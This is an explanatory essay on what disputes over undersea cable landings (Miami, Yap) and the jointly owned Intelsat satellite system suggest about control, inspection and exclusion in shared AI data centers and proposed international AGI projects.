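# What disputes over undersea cables and satellite ground stations teach about shared AI data centers

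## How cables, ground stations and shared data centers work

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of specialized chips that train and run AI models, along with the power supply, cooling and networking the chips need. The largest cost billions of dollars, and some governments and companies now split the expense. Sharing a data center raises the questions of who decides what runs on it, who may inspect it, and who can cut off another's access.

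Like shared data centers, undersea telecommunications cables and satellite ground stations are expensive, often have several owners or users, and need a site on some state's territory, which gives that state a say in how they are used. Governments have had disputes over cables for about a century and over ground stations since the 1960s. The resulting rules are useful precedents for shared data centers, but some won't apply because data centers process data and cables only move it. Many of the disputes were about who held a particular piece of equipment, so it helps to know what each piece does.

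### A message through a cable

Undersea cables carry more than 99 percent of the data that moves between continents, according to the research firm TeleGeography, which counts 596 systems in service. A message bound for another continent travels over a country's land network to the submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE), which turns the electrical signal into laser light and sends it down a glass fiber. Matching equipment at the far end turns it back. Each fiber normally carries light one way, so a connection takes two, and engineers count fibers in pairs. A cable is about as wide as a garden hose for most of the crossing and holds several fiber pairs, which can have different owners.

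Light fades with distance, so cables longer than 500 kilometers contain repeaters, which are amplifiers on the seabed that need electricity. According to *What Is a Cable Landing Station?* (2024), a guide from the data center company Equinix, power feed equipment on shore sends a constant current of up to one ampere, at high voltage, through a copper conductor inside the cable. That conductor serves every fiber pair, so the owner of a single pair can choose its own terminal equipment but has to rely on the shared power supply.

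At sea, the message may reach a branching unit, a fork that lets one cable serve several landing points. Some branching units divide the fibers. TAT-8, the first transatlantic fiber-optic cable, used one to land one fiber pair in the United Kingdom and the other in France. According to the test-equipment maker VIAVI, other units send particular wavelengths of light to particular stations and let the rest pass. In either design, a country at the end of a branch depends on certain fibers or wavelengths, and the main line can keep working without that branch.

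The cable comes ashore at a landing station, a secure building near the coast. This building once held all the important machinery, but in many newer systems it holds little more than the power feed equipment, according to the industry post *SubOptic 2025 Presentation* (2025). Each owner now lights its own fibers and can put its terminal equipment anywhere. On 2Africa, a cable around the African continent, most of the owners with traffic in Senegal placed their terminal equipment in one shared facility, while Facebook put its own in a different data center. Operators can also configure, test and repair modern terminal equipment remotely, even from another country. *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025), an order from the US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), therefore counts terminal equipment as part of the cable system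 whether it is near the shore or far inland.

A cable needs a landing right to come ashore, which is a state's permission to bring it onto that state's territory. Satellite companies use the same term for permission to offer their service in a country. The state on whose territory an installation stands is its host state. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state has sovereignty over the water up to 12 nautical miles from its shore. Beyond that line it can do much less, even against a ship that cuts a cable, a limit that the essay *Toward Undersea Cable Resilience* criticizes. A host state therefore has most of its power over a cable's owners within those 12 miles, and that power is strongest before the cable lands. In the United States, the owners must have a license before they land a cable from abroad, and the license expires 25 years after the cable enters service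 unless the FCC renews it.

### Consortiums and rights of use

Telecommunications carriers traditionally formed a consortium to pay for a cable and own it jointly, each with a share of its capacity. The owners usually divide the capacity into Minimum Investment Units, a method described in HMRC's *Telecommunications licences and rights*, guidance from the British tax authority. A carrier that pays for 150 units in a cable of 1,000 holds 15 percent of the capacity and, commonly, a similar share of the costs and the votes. In the late 1990s private companies began to build cables alone and sell the capacity.

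Both arrangements survive, but Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are now among the main investors. A handful of such content providers use 74 percent of international capacity. TeleGeography compares many of the new cables to a condominium, because one large company keeps most of the fiber pairs and sells or swaps the rest to carriers and others. The owners hire other companies to make the cables, and four specialized firms, from the United States, France, Japan and China, build the vast majority of systems.

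A company can also use a cable without owning any of it. Long-term users usually buy an indefeasible right of use (IRU), a contract that gives them exclusive access to some or all of a cable's capacity and that the seller cannot annul. HMRC notes that buyers often commit for the rest of the cable's design life. According to the FCC's draft of *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026), an IRU typically lasts 10 to 20 years and an ordinary lease one to five.

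A buyer's control depends less on the length of the contract than on what it covers. A buyer of lit capacity gets bandwidth on a fiber that someone else operates, while a buyer of dark fiber gets only the fiber itself, pays up front and then contributes to maintenance, and installs its own terminal equipment at the ends. The dark fiber buyer can then run the fiber much like a private cable, monitoring and routing its own traffic, choosing its own suppliers, and reselling part of the fiber to others, who may add their own terminal equipment. Owners can also divide one fiber's wavelengths among several users, giving each a "virtual fiber pair".

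A company with no share in a cable can therefore have more control over part of it than a small member of the consortium has. The FCC concluded that operating the terminal equipment is operating the cable, because the equipment's owner can see, control or stop the traffic, and keeps some of that ability even after leasing the equipment to someone else. Trade associations for cable companies had mostly resisted the idea, but the FCC voted in June 2026 to require owners and operators of terminal equipment to hold licenses.

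The word "indefeasible" can also mislead, because the contract binds the seller but not a government that withdraws the cable's license. INCOMPAS, a trade association of network companies, warned the FCC that losing a license could leave a cable unusable and wipe out the investments of both its operators and its capacity holders.

### Why a ground station stands where it does

A ground station, or earth station, is an antenna site on land that exchanges signals with satellites. A satellite's owner uses it to send commands, check the satellite's condition, and collect what the satellite delivers, such as images, measurements or telephone calls. Radio signals at the frequencies satellites use travel in nearly straight lines, so the station can communicate with a satellite only while the satellite is above the station's horizon.

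A ground station can reach a satellite in low orbit only when the satellite passes nearby. Consider a satellite that circles at a height of 800 kilometers on a path close to both poles, as many weather and imaging satellites do. If the station's antenna needs the satellite at least 5 degrees above the horizon, the station must be within about 2,500 kilometers, or 23 degrees of arc, of the point directly below the satellite. The satellite circles Earth in about 100 minutes, a little more than 14 times a day. Because Earth turns, each lap crosses the equator about 25 degrees west of the one before. A station on the equator therefore gets only three or four passes a day, with gaps of many hours.

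The laps converge near the poles. The path of such a satellite typically comes within 9 degrees of each pole. An antenna at 78 degrees north is 12 degrees from the pole, so the path always comes within 21 degrees of the antenna, inside the 23-degree limit. The antenna therefore gets a pass on every lap. Each pass lasts roughly six to thirteen minutes. For a satellite at 500 kilometers, the limit is only about 17 degrees, and the same antenna gets a pass on most laps but not all. A satellite owner with access to such a site can download the satellite's stored data about every hour and a half, and correct a fault on the next lap instead of half a day later.

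Few states have land near the poles, so the owner of a satellite in a polar orbit often has to rent antenna time from a foreign station or build on foreign soil. Owners of satellites in much higher orbits can also need foreign stations. A satellite about 36,000 kilometers above the equator keeps pace with Earth's rotation and appears to hang over one spot, so a single antenna can stay in contact with it all day. But the antenna must be within the satellite's view, and a state that wants a satellite over the far side of the world may have no territory there. Relay satellites can pass signals around the curve of the Earth, but building and running them costs money.

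The host state of a ground station can control it in several ways, because the station needs a site, a building permit, a license to use radio frequencies, electricity, and a land line or cable to carry the data away. The satellite's owner has to ask the host for all of these, even though the satellite itself may be out of reach of the host's law.

### Five roles in an AI data center

An AI data center is a cooled hall filled with racks of chips, built on land with a large power connection. Fast internal networks join the chips so that thousands can work on one task, and software divides them among jobs. Users send in data and programs over the internet or a private line and get back results. Training a model produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. The term "AI compute" covers the chips and their power, cooling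 and networking.

Five parties can have a hand in this.

| Role | What the party holds | What it can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | The site, often under a long lease to others | Set the terms of the lease, or let it run out |
| Building owner | The hall, its cooling and its power connection | Control the doors and cut the electricity |
| Chip owner | The chips and usually the network between them | Choose who may rent them, or sell them where export rules allow |
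| Operator | The day-to-day administration of the machines | Admit users, schedule jobs, keep logs, close an account |
| User | A right to run work on some of the chips | Pick the data and the model, and take away the results |

A cloud company that trains its own models in its own hall fills all five roles, but the roles can also be split among many parties. Suppose three governments fund a data center in one of their countries. A town leases out the land, and a property company owns the hall. A company owned equally by the three governments owns the chips. A cloud provider from a fourth country operates them, and universities and startups from all three states submit work. Each government can call the data center its own, though none of them operates the machines.

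Many data center projects already involve more than one country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States and records, where possible, who operated, owned and funded each one and who supplied the hardware. Foreign governments or companies were involved in 537 of them. US companies operated 18 percent of the projects, which accounted for 48 percent of the total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, US companies operated 56 percent by investment value.

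The figures are rough because data collection ended in 2024, investment value stands in for computing capacity, and the researchers found no operator for 53 percent of the projects. Their definition of an operator is also broader than the table's. It includes cloud providers and companies that run the building, and a company that runs only the building may never touch the machines. Even so, a government that pays for a data center at home has a fair chance of ending up with a foreign operator.

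A state has authority over what happens on its territory and over its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. The host state and the operator's home state can therefore both claim the right to give orders about the same data center, though Richardson and colleagues caution that neither claim amounts to control until somebody can enforce it. Owning a building without controlling it may matter little. In 2025 the FCC stopped requiring a license from companies that own a cable landing station but don't control it, and kept the requirement for companies that do.

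### Control, inspection and exclusion

Any installation of this kind raises questions of control (who decides how it is used), inspection (who may check that use) and exclusion (who can be shut out, and by whom).

The answers on paper can differ from the answers in practice, most of all for control. In the invented data center, the three governments have equal votes in the company that owns the chips. They can vote to reserve a third of the chips for each country, but the foreign operator's staff enter the settings that carry out the vote, and an instruction from the operator's own government might reach them first. On a cable, the consortium's committee decides on repairs and upgrades, but the holder of a dark fiber pair decides, without asking the committee, what travels over it.

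How much inspectors learn depends on what they can access. A host state's officials might have the right to enter a ground station and count the antennas without learning what the signals contain. In a data center, inspectors can tell from a power meter that the chips are busy and from the operator's logs whose job is running, but they need access to the job itself to learn what it is for. A user with a valuable model will resist giving that access, since an inspector who can read everything may also be able to copy the model's weights.

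Several actors can exclude a party from a shared installation. The host state can refuse a landing right or a permit, co-owners can refuse to sell a share, and an operator can close an account. A supplier state's firms make the essential equipment, and its export rules decide who gets it. That state can keep a partner out, or stop the project before anyone lays a cable or switches on a chip, even if it neither owns a share of the installation nor hosts it.

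## The cable disputes over Miami and Yap, 1919 to 1922

In 1920 the US government refused to let a cable land in the United States even though an American telegraph company, Western Union, was paying for it. Western Union had agreed to lay the cable from Miami Beach to Barbados, where it would join a cable to Brazil that a British company, Western Telegraph, would lay. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *United States v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1921), Brazil had given Western Telegraph a monopoly that kept American companies from running cables directly between the United States and Brazil.

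Western Union had first sought its own cable connection to Brazil. In 1918 it turned down a Brazilian concession for a cable to the Caribbean because Brazil would not let it choose a landing point other than Belém or run the cable "directly or indirectly". The company suspected that Western Telegraph was behind the refusal, according to a telegram in the U.S. Department of State's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Brazil (Morgan)*.

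The US government objected to the Miami cable partly because of the British company's monopoly in Brazil and partly because of what the company might do with the messages. Secretary of State Bainbridge Colby told President Woodrow Wilson in a letter that American businesses were complaining of delayed telegrams and of a company revealing the contents to help British competitors. Elihu Root Jr., a lawyer for the rival US firm All America Cables, argued that blocking the landing might make the British company give up its monopoly. Western Union's president, Newcomb Carlton, replied that the government was protecting a monopoly held by All America.

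### Warships off Miami

Western Union chartered a British ship, the *Colonia*, to lay the cable. The ship left London on July 15, 1920, and when it reached Virginia, the captain learned that the company still had no permit. The telegraph museum PK Porthcurno recounts the voyage from the ship's records in *Colonia vs the U.S. Navy*. The Navy sent four destroyers with orders to prevent the landing, though a wire report in the Dominion, *Blocking a Cable* (1920), put the number at five. On August 6 the British vice-consul in Miami boarded the *Colonia* with US officers and told the captain to anchor outside American waters, and the captain also learned that the Navy could use force.

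Those waters then reached only three nautical miles from shore. A US admiral conceded that the Navy couldn't stop anyone from laying cable beyond them, so the *Colonia* left one end of Western Union's cable on a buoy just outside the limit and laid the rest to Barbados, leaving only the few miles to the beach unfinished.

The company then tried to go around the blockade. It had three cables between Key West and Cuba, and proposed to splice one of them into the unfinished line and exchange messages with the British company in the West Indies. Wilson revoked the permit for one of the Cuban cables and offered a new permit for all three, which Western Union refused. Washington could probably have closed the Cuban end as well. In December 1920 the US minister in Havana reported that Cuba's president would suspend the company's concession if the United States asked (Long 1920, *The Minister in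 Cuba (Long) to the Acting Secretary of State*). Long heard this from All America's lawyer in Havana, who had an obvious interest in saying so.

The government also asked a federal court in New York to forbid the landing and to keep Brazilian messages off the Cuban cable. Judge Augustus Hand refused in February 1921. In *United States v. Western Union Telegraph Co.*, Hand (1921) wrote that Congress could regulate cables under its power over foreign commerce, but that its failure to do so did not give that power to the president. He reasoned that a president who could stop a cable without a statute could as easily stop imports of silk or steel. He accepted that a president could repel an attack without waiting for Congress, but nobody had suggested that Western Union had a hostile purpose.

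The appeals court agreed. It found no settled practice to support the president's claim, because Congress had authorized some cables, presidents had authorized others, and companies had landed some with no permit. The judges were also inclined to think that an existing law on telegraph lines gave Western Union the right to land its cable.

The ruling didn't change the Navy's position. On March 5, 1921, the day after Warren Harding succeeded Wilson, a Navy submarine chaser fired across the bow of Western Union's own cable ship about four miles off Miami Beach. The Navy arrested the crew and released them that night, according to the newspaper report *U.S. Sub Chaser Fires Shot at Cable Ship* (1921). Carlton said the ship was only there to test the cable. PK Porthcurno dismisses a similar story about the *Colonia* as a newspaper's exaggeration, but that story most likely just named the wrong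 ship.

### The Cable Landing License Act

With the courts against it, the government turned to Congress. Harding's secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, told a House committee that Western Union's own suit to stop the Navy from interfering had created an emergency, according to the Dominion's *Foreign Cables* (1921). Congress passed the law within weeks. The *Act of May 27, 1921*, now known as the Cable Landing License Act, forbids anyone to land or operate a cable between the United States and a foreign country without a written license from the president. The president may withhold or revoke the license, after notice and a hearing, if satisfied that doing so will

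- help to secure rights to land or operate cables in foreign countries,
- help to maintain the rights or interests of the United States or its citizens in foreign countries, or
- promote the security of the United States.

The president may also attach conditions that ensure fair rates and service, but may not give a licensee exclusive landing rights. A court can order the removal of an unlicensed cable, and anyone who knowingly helps to land one faces a fine of up to $5,000 or up to a year in prison.

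The first ground lets the president refuse a harmless cable with American owners because the refusal may help an American company land a cable in another country. The president can also revoke a license on this ground, so even a working cable can be used as leverage. A government that applied this rule to data centers could delay a partner's project to win access to chips or power in the partner's country, without finding any fault with the project. The owner can object at the hearing, but can do little when the reason is another country's policy.

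US landing licenses still rest on the 1921 act, and Opderbeck, in *Untwisting the Security of Undersea Internet Cables*, describes the regulation of landing stations as the one exception to a hands-off American approach to internet cables. The jurist George Grafton Wilson welcomed the act as confirmation of a policy that dated from about 1869, though his *Landing and Operation of Submarine Cables in the United States* (1922) admitted that some official rulings had departed from it. The appeals court had seen those departures as a reason to deny that a president could block a cable without a statute, and the act made the disagreement moot. The case was before the Supreme Court when the act passed, and the parties later consented to a reversal of Hand's judgment, so the Court never settled the question.

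### What the refusal won

By early 1922 Western Telegraph had resolved to waive its exclusive rights in South America. The British Foreign Office thought this met Washington's conditions and noted that the company had approached the South American governments itself. Hughes still withheld the license. He explained in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Harvey)* that the monopolies came from agreements between a company and a government, which one party could not cancel alone. The waiver would take effect only when the governments concerned accepted both it and a matching waiver from All America, which held monopolies on the west coast. In July 1922 Hughes was waiting for Argentina's response. On August 11 Riddle (1922) reported in *The Ambassador in Argentina (Riddle) to the Secretary of State* that Argentina no longer saw the British contract as an obstacle to equal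 rights for an American company.

PK Porthcurno says that the cable's shore end was eventually laid because of the court rulings. The diplomatic papers are more consistent with a bargain. Hughes was still refusing to let the cable land more than a year after Western Union's victories in court, and by then Congress had given the president the power that the courts had said he lacked.

The refusal seems to have opened South America to competition in about two years. This was possible because the cable was worth little without the American market at its northern end, and because Washington could also block the detour through Cuba. The British government helped by ordering the *Colonia* to wait. A state with a smaller market, or with a neighbor willing to host the landing, would have had less leverage.

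Some of the harm fell on Americans. Western Union's investment lay idle on the seabed while, by the newspaper's account, messages to eastern South America went by way of Europe. All America Cables had to give up its own exclusive rights.

The refusal also gave Britain a reason to oppose American cables elsewhere. American companies wanted to land cables in the Azores, and British diplomats opposed them in Lisbon. A Foreign Office official pointed out that the company expecting to lose business in the Azores was also the one suffering at Miami. In *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Harvey) to the Secretary of State*, Harvey did not think the opposition was pure retaliation, because the official would not promise to end it even if the Miami permit came through. Hughes denied any connection between the two cases and called the British opposition unwarranted because the Americans wanted no exclusive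 rights in the Azores.

### Yap: rights on another state's island

The United States was the host state at Miami, but in the western Pacific it wanted access. Cables to Guam, Shanghai and Menado in the Dutch East Indies met at Yap, a small island that Germany had held until the First World War. In the Treaty of Versailles, Germany gave up its overseas territories in favor of five victorious powers, including the United States. The other four agreed that Japan should receive Germany's islands north of the equator as a League of Nations mandate, a right to govern them subject to duties toward the League.

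The United States had not ratified the treaty or joined in the agreement on the mandate. It argued that Yap should be under international control, and it wanted at least a share in the cable to Guam, an American territory. Japan insisted on controlling that cable and had British and French support, according to a short history of the dispute by the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency. A communications conference in 1920 and 1921 failed to settle the matter.

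In December 1921 Senator Henry Cabot Lodge made it clear that the United States would accept a new treaty on the Pacific only if there was a deal over Yap, The Spectator (1921) reported. Besides the treaty, Japan stood to gain American consent to its mandate. The two governments signed a convention on February 11, 1922, which the Naval War College's *International Law Documents* reprints in full.

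The United States consents in Article I to Japan's administration of the islands. Although the United States was not a member of the League, Article II gives Americans the benefit of several promises Japan had made to it, including a ban on military bases and fortifications. Japan agreed to send Washington a copy of its annual report on the mandate. Any later change in the mandate's terms would not affect American rights unless the United States agreed to it.

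Article III gives Americans access to Yap "on a footing of entire equality with Japan" to land and operate the Guam cable and any cable they lay later. It does not specify who owns the Guam cable. It grants the same equality for radio, but suspends the right to build an American station for as long as Japan runs an adequate station that serves everyone without discrimination. The convention names no one to judge whether the Japanese station is adequate.

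Article IV deals with the ways in which a host state could grant equal access and then make it useless:

- **Permits.** Americans need no permit or license to land and operate cables.
- **Entry and residence.** They may live on the island without restriction, and move themselves and their property in and out freely.
- **Property.** They may acquire land, buildings and equipment on equal terms with Japanese citizens. If they cannot get what they need for communications, Japan must expropriate it for them. Japan may not expropriate their communications property.
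- **Taxation.** Japan may not tax or charge fees on their cables or radio stations, or on their property, people or ships.
- **Policing.** Japan may not apply discriminatory police regulations.
- **Censorship.** Nobody may censor or supervise cable or radio messages or operations.

Under the permit clause, an American company could land a cable on Yap without a license. But a Japanese company needed a license to land one on Guam, because the act that Congress had passed nine months earlier covers every US territory. The president could refuse that license as a bargaining move.

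The ban on censorship addressed a grievance that Washington also had against Britain. In December 1920 the State Department had complained to London about interference with American telegrams, which it said was why businesses wanted cables free of foreign control. *The British Ambassador (Geddes) to the Secretary of State* answered that 52 of the 56 complaints were about two years old and that the accusers gave too little detail to trace their messages. Britain could trace eleven telegrams, all from the US military mission in Berlin, and found that they took an average of forty minutes to pass from the British post office to the American companies in London. Geddes's figures show how hard it is for a customer to prove interference by whoever handles the messages, though they don't prove that nobody read or delayed the other telegrams. A ban on all supervision spares the customer from arguing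 about which supervision is abusive, but a secret copy of a message would still be hard to detect.

A comparable agreement for a data center would let a foreign partner bring in its own staff and equipment and run its own work, and no host official would have the right to inspect it. A host that feared someone might use the chips to build a weapon would find these terms hard to accept today, because the clause that protects private messages would also stop the host from checking.

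### The Yap guarantees before the war

The convention's weak point was enforcement. Under the mandate, a League member could take a dispute with Japan to the Permanent Court of International Justice. The convention gave Americans the benefit of three of the mandate's articles, but not the one on disputes, and it created no court or commission of its own. If Japan broke a promise, the United States could protest or use its leverage on other issues, as it had in 1921.

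Inspection was also uneven. American residents on Yap would notice a new tax or a censor in the cable office. For the hundreds of other islands, the United States had Japan's own annual report and a promise, in notes exchanged on the day of signing, of "the usual comity" when American ships visited. Comity meant customary courtesy, which is much weaker than a right of entry. In the 1930s Japan increasingly kept foreign ships and visitors away from the islands. Americans suspected it of secretly fortifying them but had no agreed way to check.

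Japan announced its withdrawal from the League in 1933 and kept the islands. The American rights survived legally, because the convention was a separate treaty with Japan that did not depend on League membership. It is much less clear how faithfully Japan applied the cable clauses during those years, so the convention can't count as a proven success even in peacetime. In December 1941 Japan captured Guam, which gave it both ends of the cable.

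## Intelsat, the jointly owned satellite system

At Miami and on Yap, governments fought over access to cables that others owned. In 1964 a group of governments tried to avoid such fights over satellites by owning the satellites jointly. Their organization, Intelsat, launched the first global network of communications satellites. It operated under temporary agreements until 1973, then under permanent ones, and became a private company in 2001.

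The US government started Intelsat largely for political reasons. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a study by the research group Forethought, the United States was losing the space race but led in communications satellites, and it wanted influence in developing countries. It also wanted to head off AT&T, which planned a system of medium-altitude satellites that would have needed more expensive ground stations and served mostly rich countries. Congress therefore created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, in 1962. Comsat was a private company, but the president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

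Comsat could build satellites without foreign help, but an international call needs a ground station at each end. European governments considered a rival system, realized they lacked the technology, and negotiated for the best terms they could get.

### Who owned and ran what

The founding texts, reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), set different rules for the satellites and the ground stations. The members jointly owned the "space segment", meaning the satellites and the equipment that tracked and controlled them. They held it in undivided shares, so nobody owned a particular satellite or channel.

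Each member's share, called a quota, depended on its expected use of the system. The negotiators estimated this from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometers, which raised the US figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. A member paid its quota of the building costs, which the agreement put at $200 million. Comsat's 61 percent came to $122 million, and Vatican City's 0.05 percent to $100,000. If costs went higher, a member could decline to pay more and let its quota shrink.

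Comsat was the American member of Intelsat and managed the system on behalf of all the members. It chose contractors, signed contracts in its own name and operated the satellites. A committee of the members set policy and had to approve any contract above $500,000. Members could inspect the accounts, ask Comsat for the information they needed, and nominate technicians to help assess designs. But they had to accept the contracts Comsat had signed before the agreement opened for signature, and pay their share of what it had already spent.

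Members could own and operate their own ground stations. The committee had to approve a station before it could use the satellites, and judged it mainly on technical grounds. Only the member whose territory the station was on could apply for approval, so a foreign company could not set one up without that member's help. The applicant also had to make fair arrangements for everyone the station was meant to serve.

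This division removed much of the cause of the cable disputes. Each government could keep the ground station on its own soil under local control. A government that stayed out cut itself off from the system, but it couldn't stop two other countries from communicating with each other.

### The votes of 1964

Each committee member's votes equaled its quota. Forethought gives the US quota as 60.1 percent at the start, with a minimum of 50.5 percent, but these figures are inconsistent. Newcomers could receive at most 17 percent in total, and existing members' quotas shrank proportionally to make room, so the United States could be left with 83 percent of its original share. That is 49.9 percent, which is not a majority.

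The annex to the agreement lists the United States quota as 61.0 percent, and 83 percent of that is 50.6 percent. The annex is the better source, and its nineteen quotas add up to exactly 100 percent.

| Members | Percent of votes at the start | Percent if newcomers take the full 17 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European founders | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
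| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

The last column is calculated as if all the newcomers joined at once. If they joined one at a time, later arrivals also diluted the shares of earlier ones, so the US share stayed slightly higher.

The committee could settle ordinary matters by a simple majority, so the United States could win any such vote alone, but a quorum required other members with at least 8.5 votes. A member needed a 1.5 percent share to have a seat. Ten of the nineteen founders had less than that and could take part only by forming groups.

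Fourteen kinds of decision needed more than a majority. They included the type of satellite, the main parts of the budget, large contracts, launches, the price of using the system and the standards for ground stations. The votes in favor had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5, which at the start meant 73.5 votes. The other members had 39 between them, so none of these decisions could pass without the United States. The United States needed 12.5 votes from its partners. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so at least one European member had to agree.

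If the committee had not decided after 60 days, the margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5 votes for choosing the satellites for global coverage and for the budgets, contracts and launches of the system's first phases. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly the 8.5 votes required. The United States had insisted on including all three in the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans, who bargained as a bloc. Europe could therefore delay the first satellites for two months but couldn't stop them if those three countries sided with the United States.

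The cap on newcomers protected the American majority better than it protected Europe's influence. If the newcomers held their full 17 percent, an important decision would need 63.1 votes. The United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and the newcomers would together have 74.7, so if they all agreed, they could make such a decision without any votes from the European founders.

The committee made most of its decisions unanimously, according to Forethought, so members seldom had to use these rules. The rules probably still mattered, because every member knew who would win a vote.

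### The 1973 agreements

The founders had promised to replace the 1964 terms. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference. Forethought describes this promise as a concession made to get a quick agreement that favored the United States.

The United States entered the talks hoping to keep much of its control over Intelsat. The US briefing paper *INTELSAT Conference Issues* proposed that Comsat stay on as manager for the time being and that an assembly of members be "generally of low key importance". But Intelsat had about 69 members by then, and an American negotiator told the COMSAT History Project that they were more interested in an international organization than in one the United States dominated. The conference opened in February 1969 and agreed on a text in May 1971, after Japan and Australia had proposed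 a compromise.

The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973. Its text, in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981), ties each member's investment share to its use of the satellites. A board of about twenty governors replaced the old committee. Votes still depended on use, but no governor could cast more than 40 percent, and the other governors split any excess equally.

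To pass an important decision, the board needed the support of either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their shares. A United States with 40 percent of the votes therefore needed another 26.7 percent to pass a decision by the first route. It could still block that route alone, but it needed three other governors to block the second, so it no longer had a veto.

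Each state had one vote in the new Assembly of Parties, which dealt with general policy. Comsat kept a contract to run the technical side, but only for six years. By the end of 1976, it had to start answering to a director general whom the board appointed. Members also had to take legal disputes to arbitration if they couldn't settle them in a reasonable time, which the Yap convention had not required.

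Any state that belonged to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, could join Intelsat, with no political test. The Assembly could expel a state for breaking its obligations, but only if two-thirds of those voting agreed. The People's Republic of China joined in August 1977, eight months after the government in Taiwan had left.

### Keeping rivals out

Intelsat's founders wanted a single global system, and the United States used its lead in technology to get one. In July 1967, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (Rostow, 1967) set out a policy that President Lyndon Johnson had approved. The government could refuse to export satellite technology or launch a satellite if the customer would use it in a way that conflicted with the single system. Officials could investigate the real purpose of a request rather than accept the stated one. The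 policy exempted ground stations, which Intelsat needed other countries to build.

The treaty that took effect in 1973 was less restrictive. A member that wanted its own satellites for international public traffic had to consult the Assembly first. The Assembly would consider whether the new satellites might interfere with Intelsat's or cause Intelsat "significant economic harm". It had six months to respond and could only make a recommendation, so the member could go ahead anyway. Satellites used only for national security were exempt.

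The treaty only discouraged competitors to Intelsat, but under its export policy the United States could forbid them as a condition of launch. This mattered to France and West Germany, which were building a communications satellite called Symphonie and needed an American launch because Europe's own rocket program had failed. Badenoch writes in *The unfinished Symphonie* that their contract with NASA limited the satellite to experimental and humanitarian uses, which ended its prospects as a competitor to Intelsat.

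The restriction may also have led the United States to lose its monopoly on launches for the West. Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* credits the restriction with helping to unite Europe behind a larger space effort, and quotes Hubert Curien, a former head of the French space agency, who linked Symphonie to the decision to build the Ariane rocket. Airbus builds European satellites and has reason to tell the story this way, but the dates fit. Symphonie was launched on an American rocket in 1974, and Ariane first flew in 1979.

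In 1964, before the first Intelsat agreements, American officials explained their plans to Soviet diplomats in Switzerland. They said the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*. In 1968 the Soviet government proposed a rival organization, Intersputnik, which began work in the early 1970s.

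Intersputnik gave each member one vote, but it remained tiny compared with Intelsat. Forethought notes that Soviet satellite technology lagged behind and that the Soviet Union had less need for an international system because most of its long-distance traffic was domestic. Intelsat had already covered every continent for about two years when Intersputnik was created. Most states apparently preferred Intelsat's wider coverage, even with a small vote, to an equal vote in Intersputnik.

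### Privatization

Intelsat lost its near-monopoly in stages. Countries began to launch satellites for domestic traffic in the 1970s, and regional systems such as Europe's Eutelsat followed in the 1980s. The US government had protected Intelsat for about twenty years by regulating American companies' international traffic, but in 1984 President Ronald Reagan allowed private competitors. Transatlantic fiber-optic cables arrived in 1988 and took over most telephone calls.

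The treaty made it difficult for Intelsat to respond to competition because it had to charge every customer the same rate for the same type of service. When competitors forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor countries too, where it had few competitors and could have charged much more. Rich members lost interest in paying for such a system, and the end of the Cold War removed the US government's political reason for supporting it. Intelsat moved five satellites to a new company in 1998 and became a private company itself in 2001.

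The member states kept a small organization, ITSO, to make sure that the company continued to serve every country without discrimination. ITSO has 149 member states (ITSO, 2025). It relies on Intelsat for its budget, and there has been concern in recent years that Intelsat was paying too little for effective oversight (ITSO, 2026). Intelsat has since gone through bankruptcy, and the satellite company SES has bought it for $3.1 billion. ITSO still needs an agreement with SES on funding, including money for arbitration over the company's public duties (ITSO, 2026). Having to ask the company for the money to bring a case against it leaves ITSO in a weak position.

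### An "Intelsat for AGI"

People who propose an international project to build advanced AI often compare it to the Manhattan Project or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Forethought argues that early Intelsat is also a useful comparison, because AI, like satellite communication, will have mainly commercial uses. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks.

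Its main argument is that Intelsat worked. Governments jointly built a technology of commercial and strategic importance, and both the United States and its allies did better than if the Americans had acted alone. The allies got access to the technology and a say in its use, and the United States got a system that other countries wanted to join. Comsat also steered the project toward satellites that stay above one spot on the equator, which suited developing countries better than AT&T's design.

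Intelsat was also quick to set up. The governments signed the first agreements two years after Congress created Comsat, and the satellites covered the world five years later. Forethought attributes this to the American sense of urgency, the small number of negotiators, and the decision to leave the hardest questions for later. It argues that the Intelsat model would be a promising way to organize an international AGI project, but doesn't argue that such a project would be desirable.

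Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work in progress, goes further. The United States would found the project with eight allies: the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. The United States would own 52 percent, and the other founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that follow the rules, and other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. Votes would follow ownership, but only countries could vote.

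A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to train into the AI or whether to release model weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders together would have 67 percent of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed.

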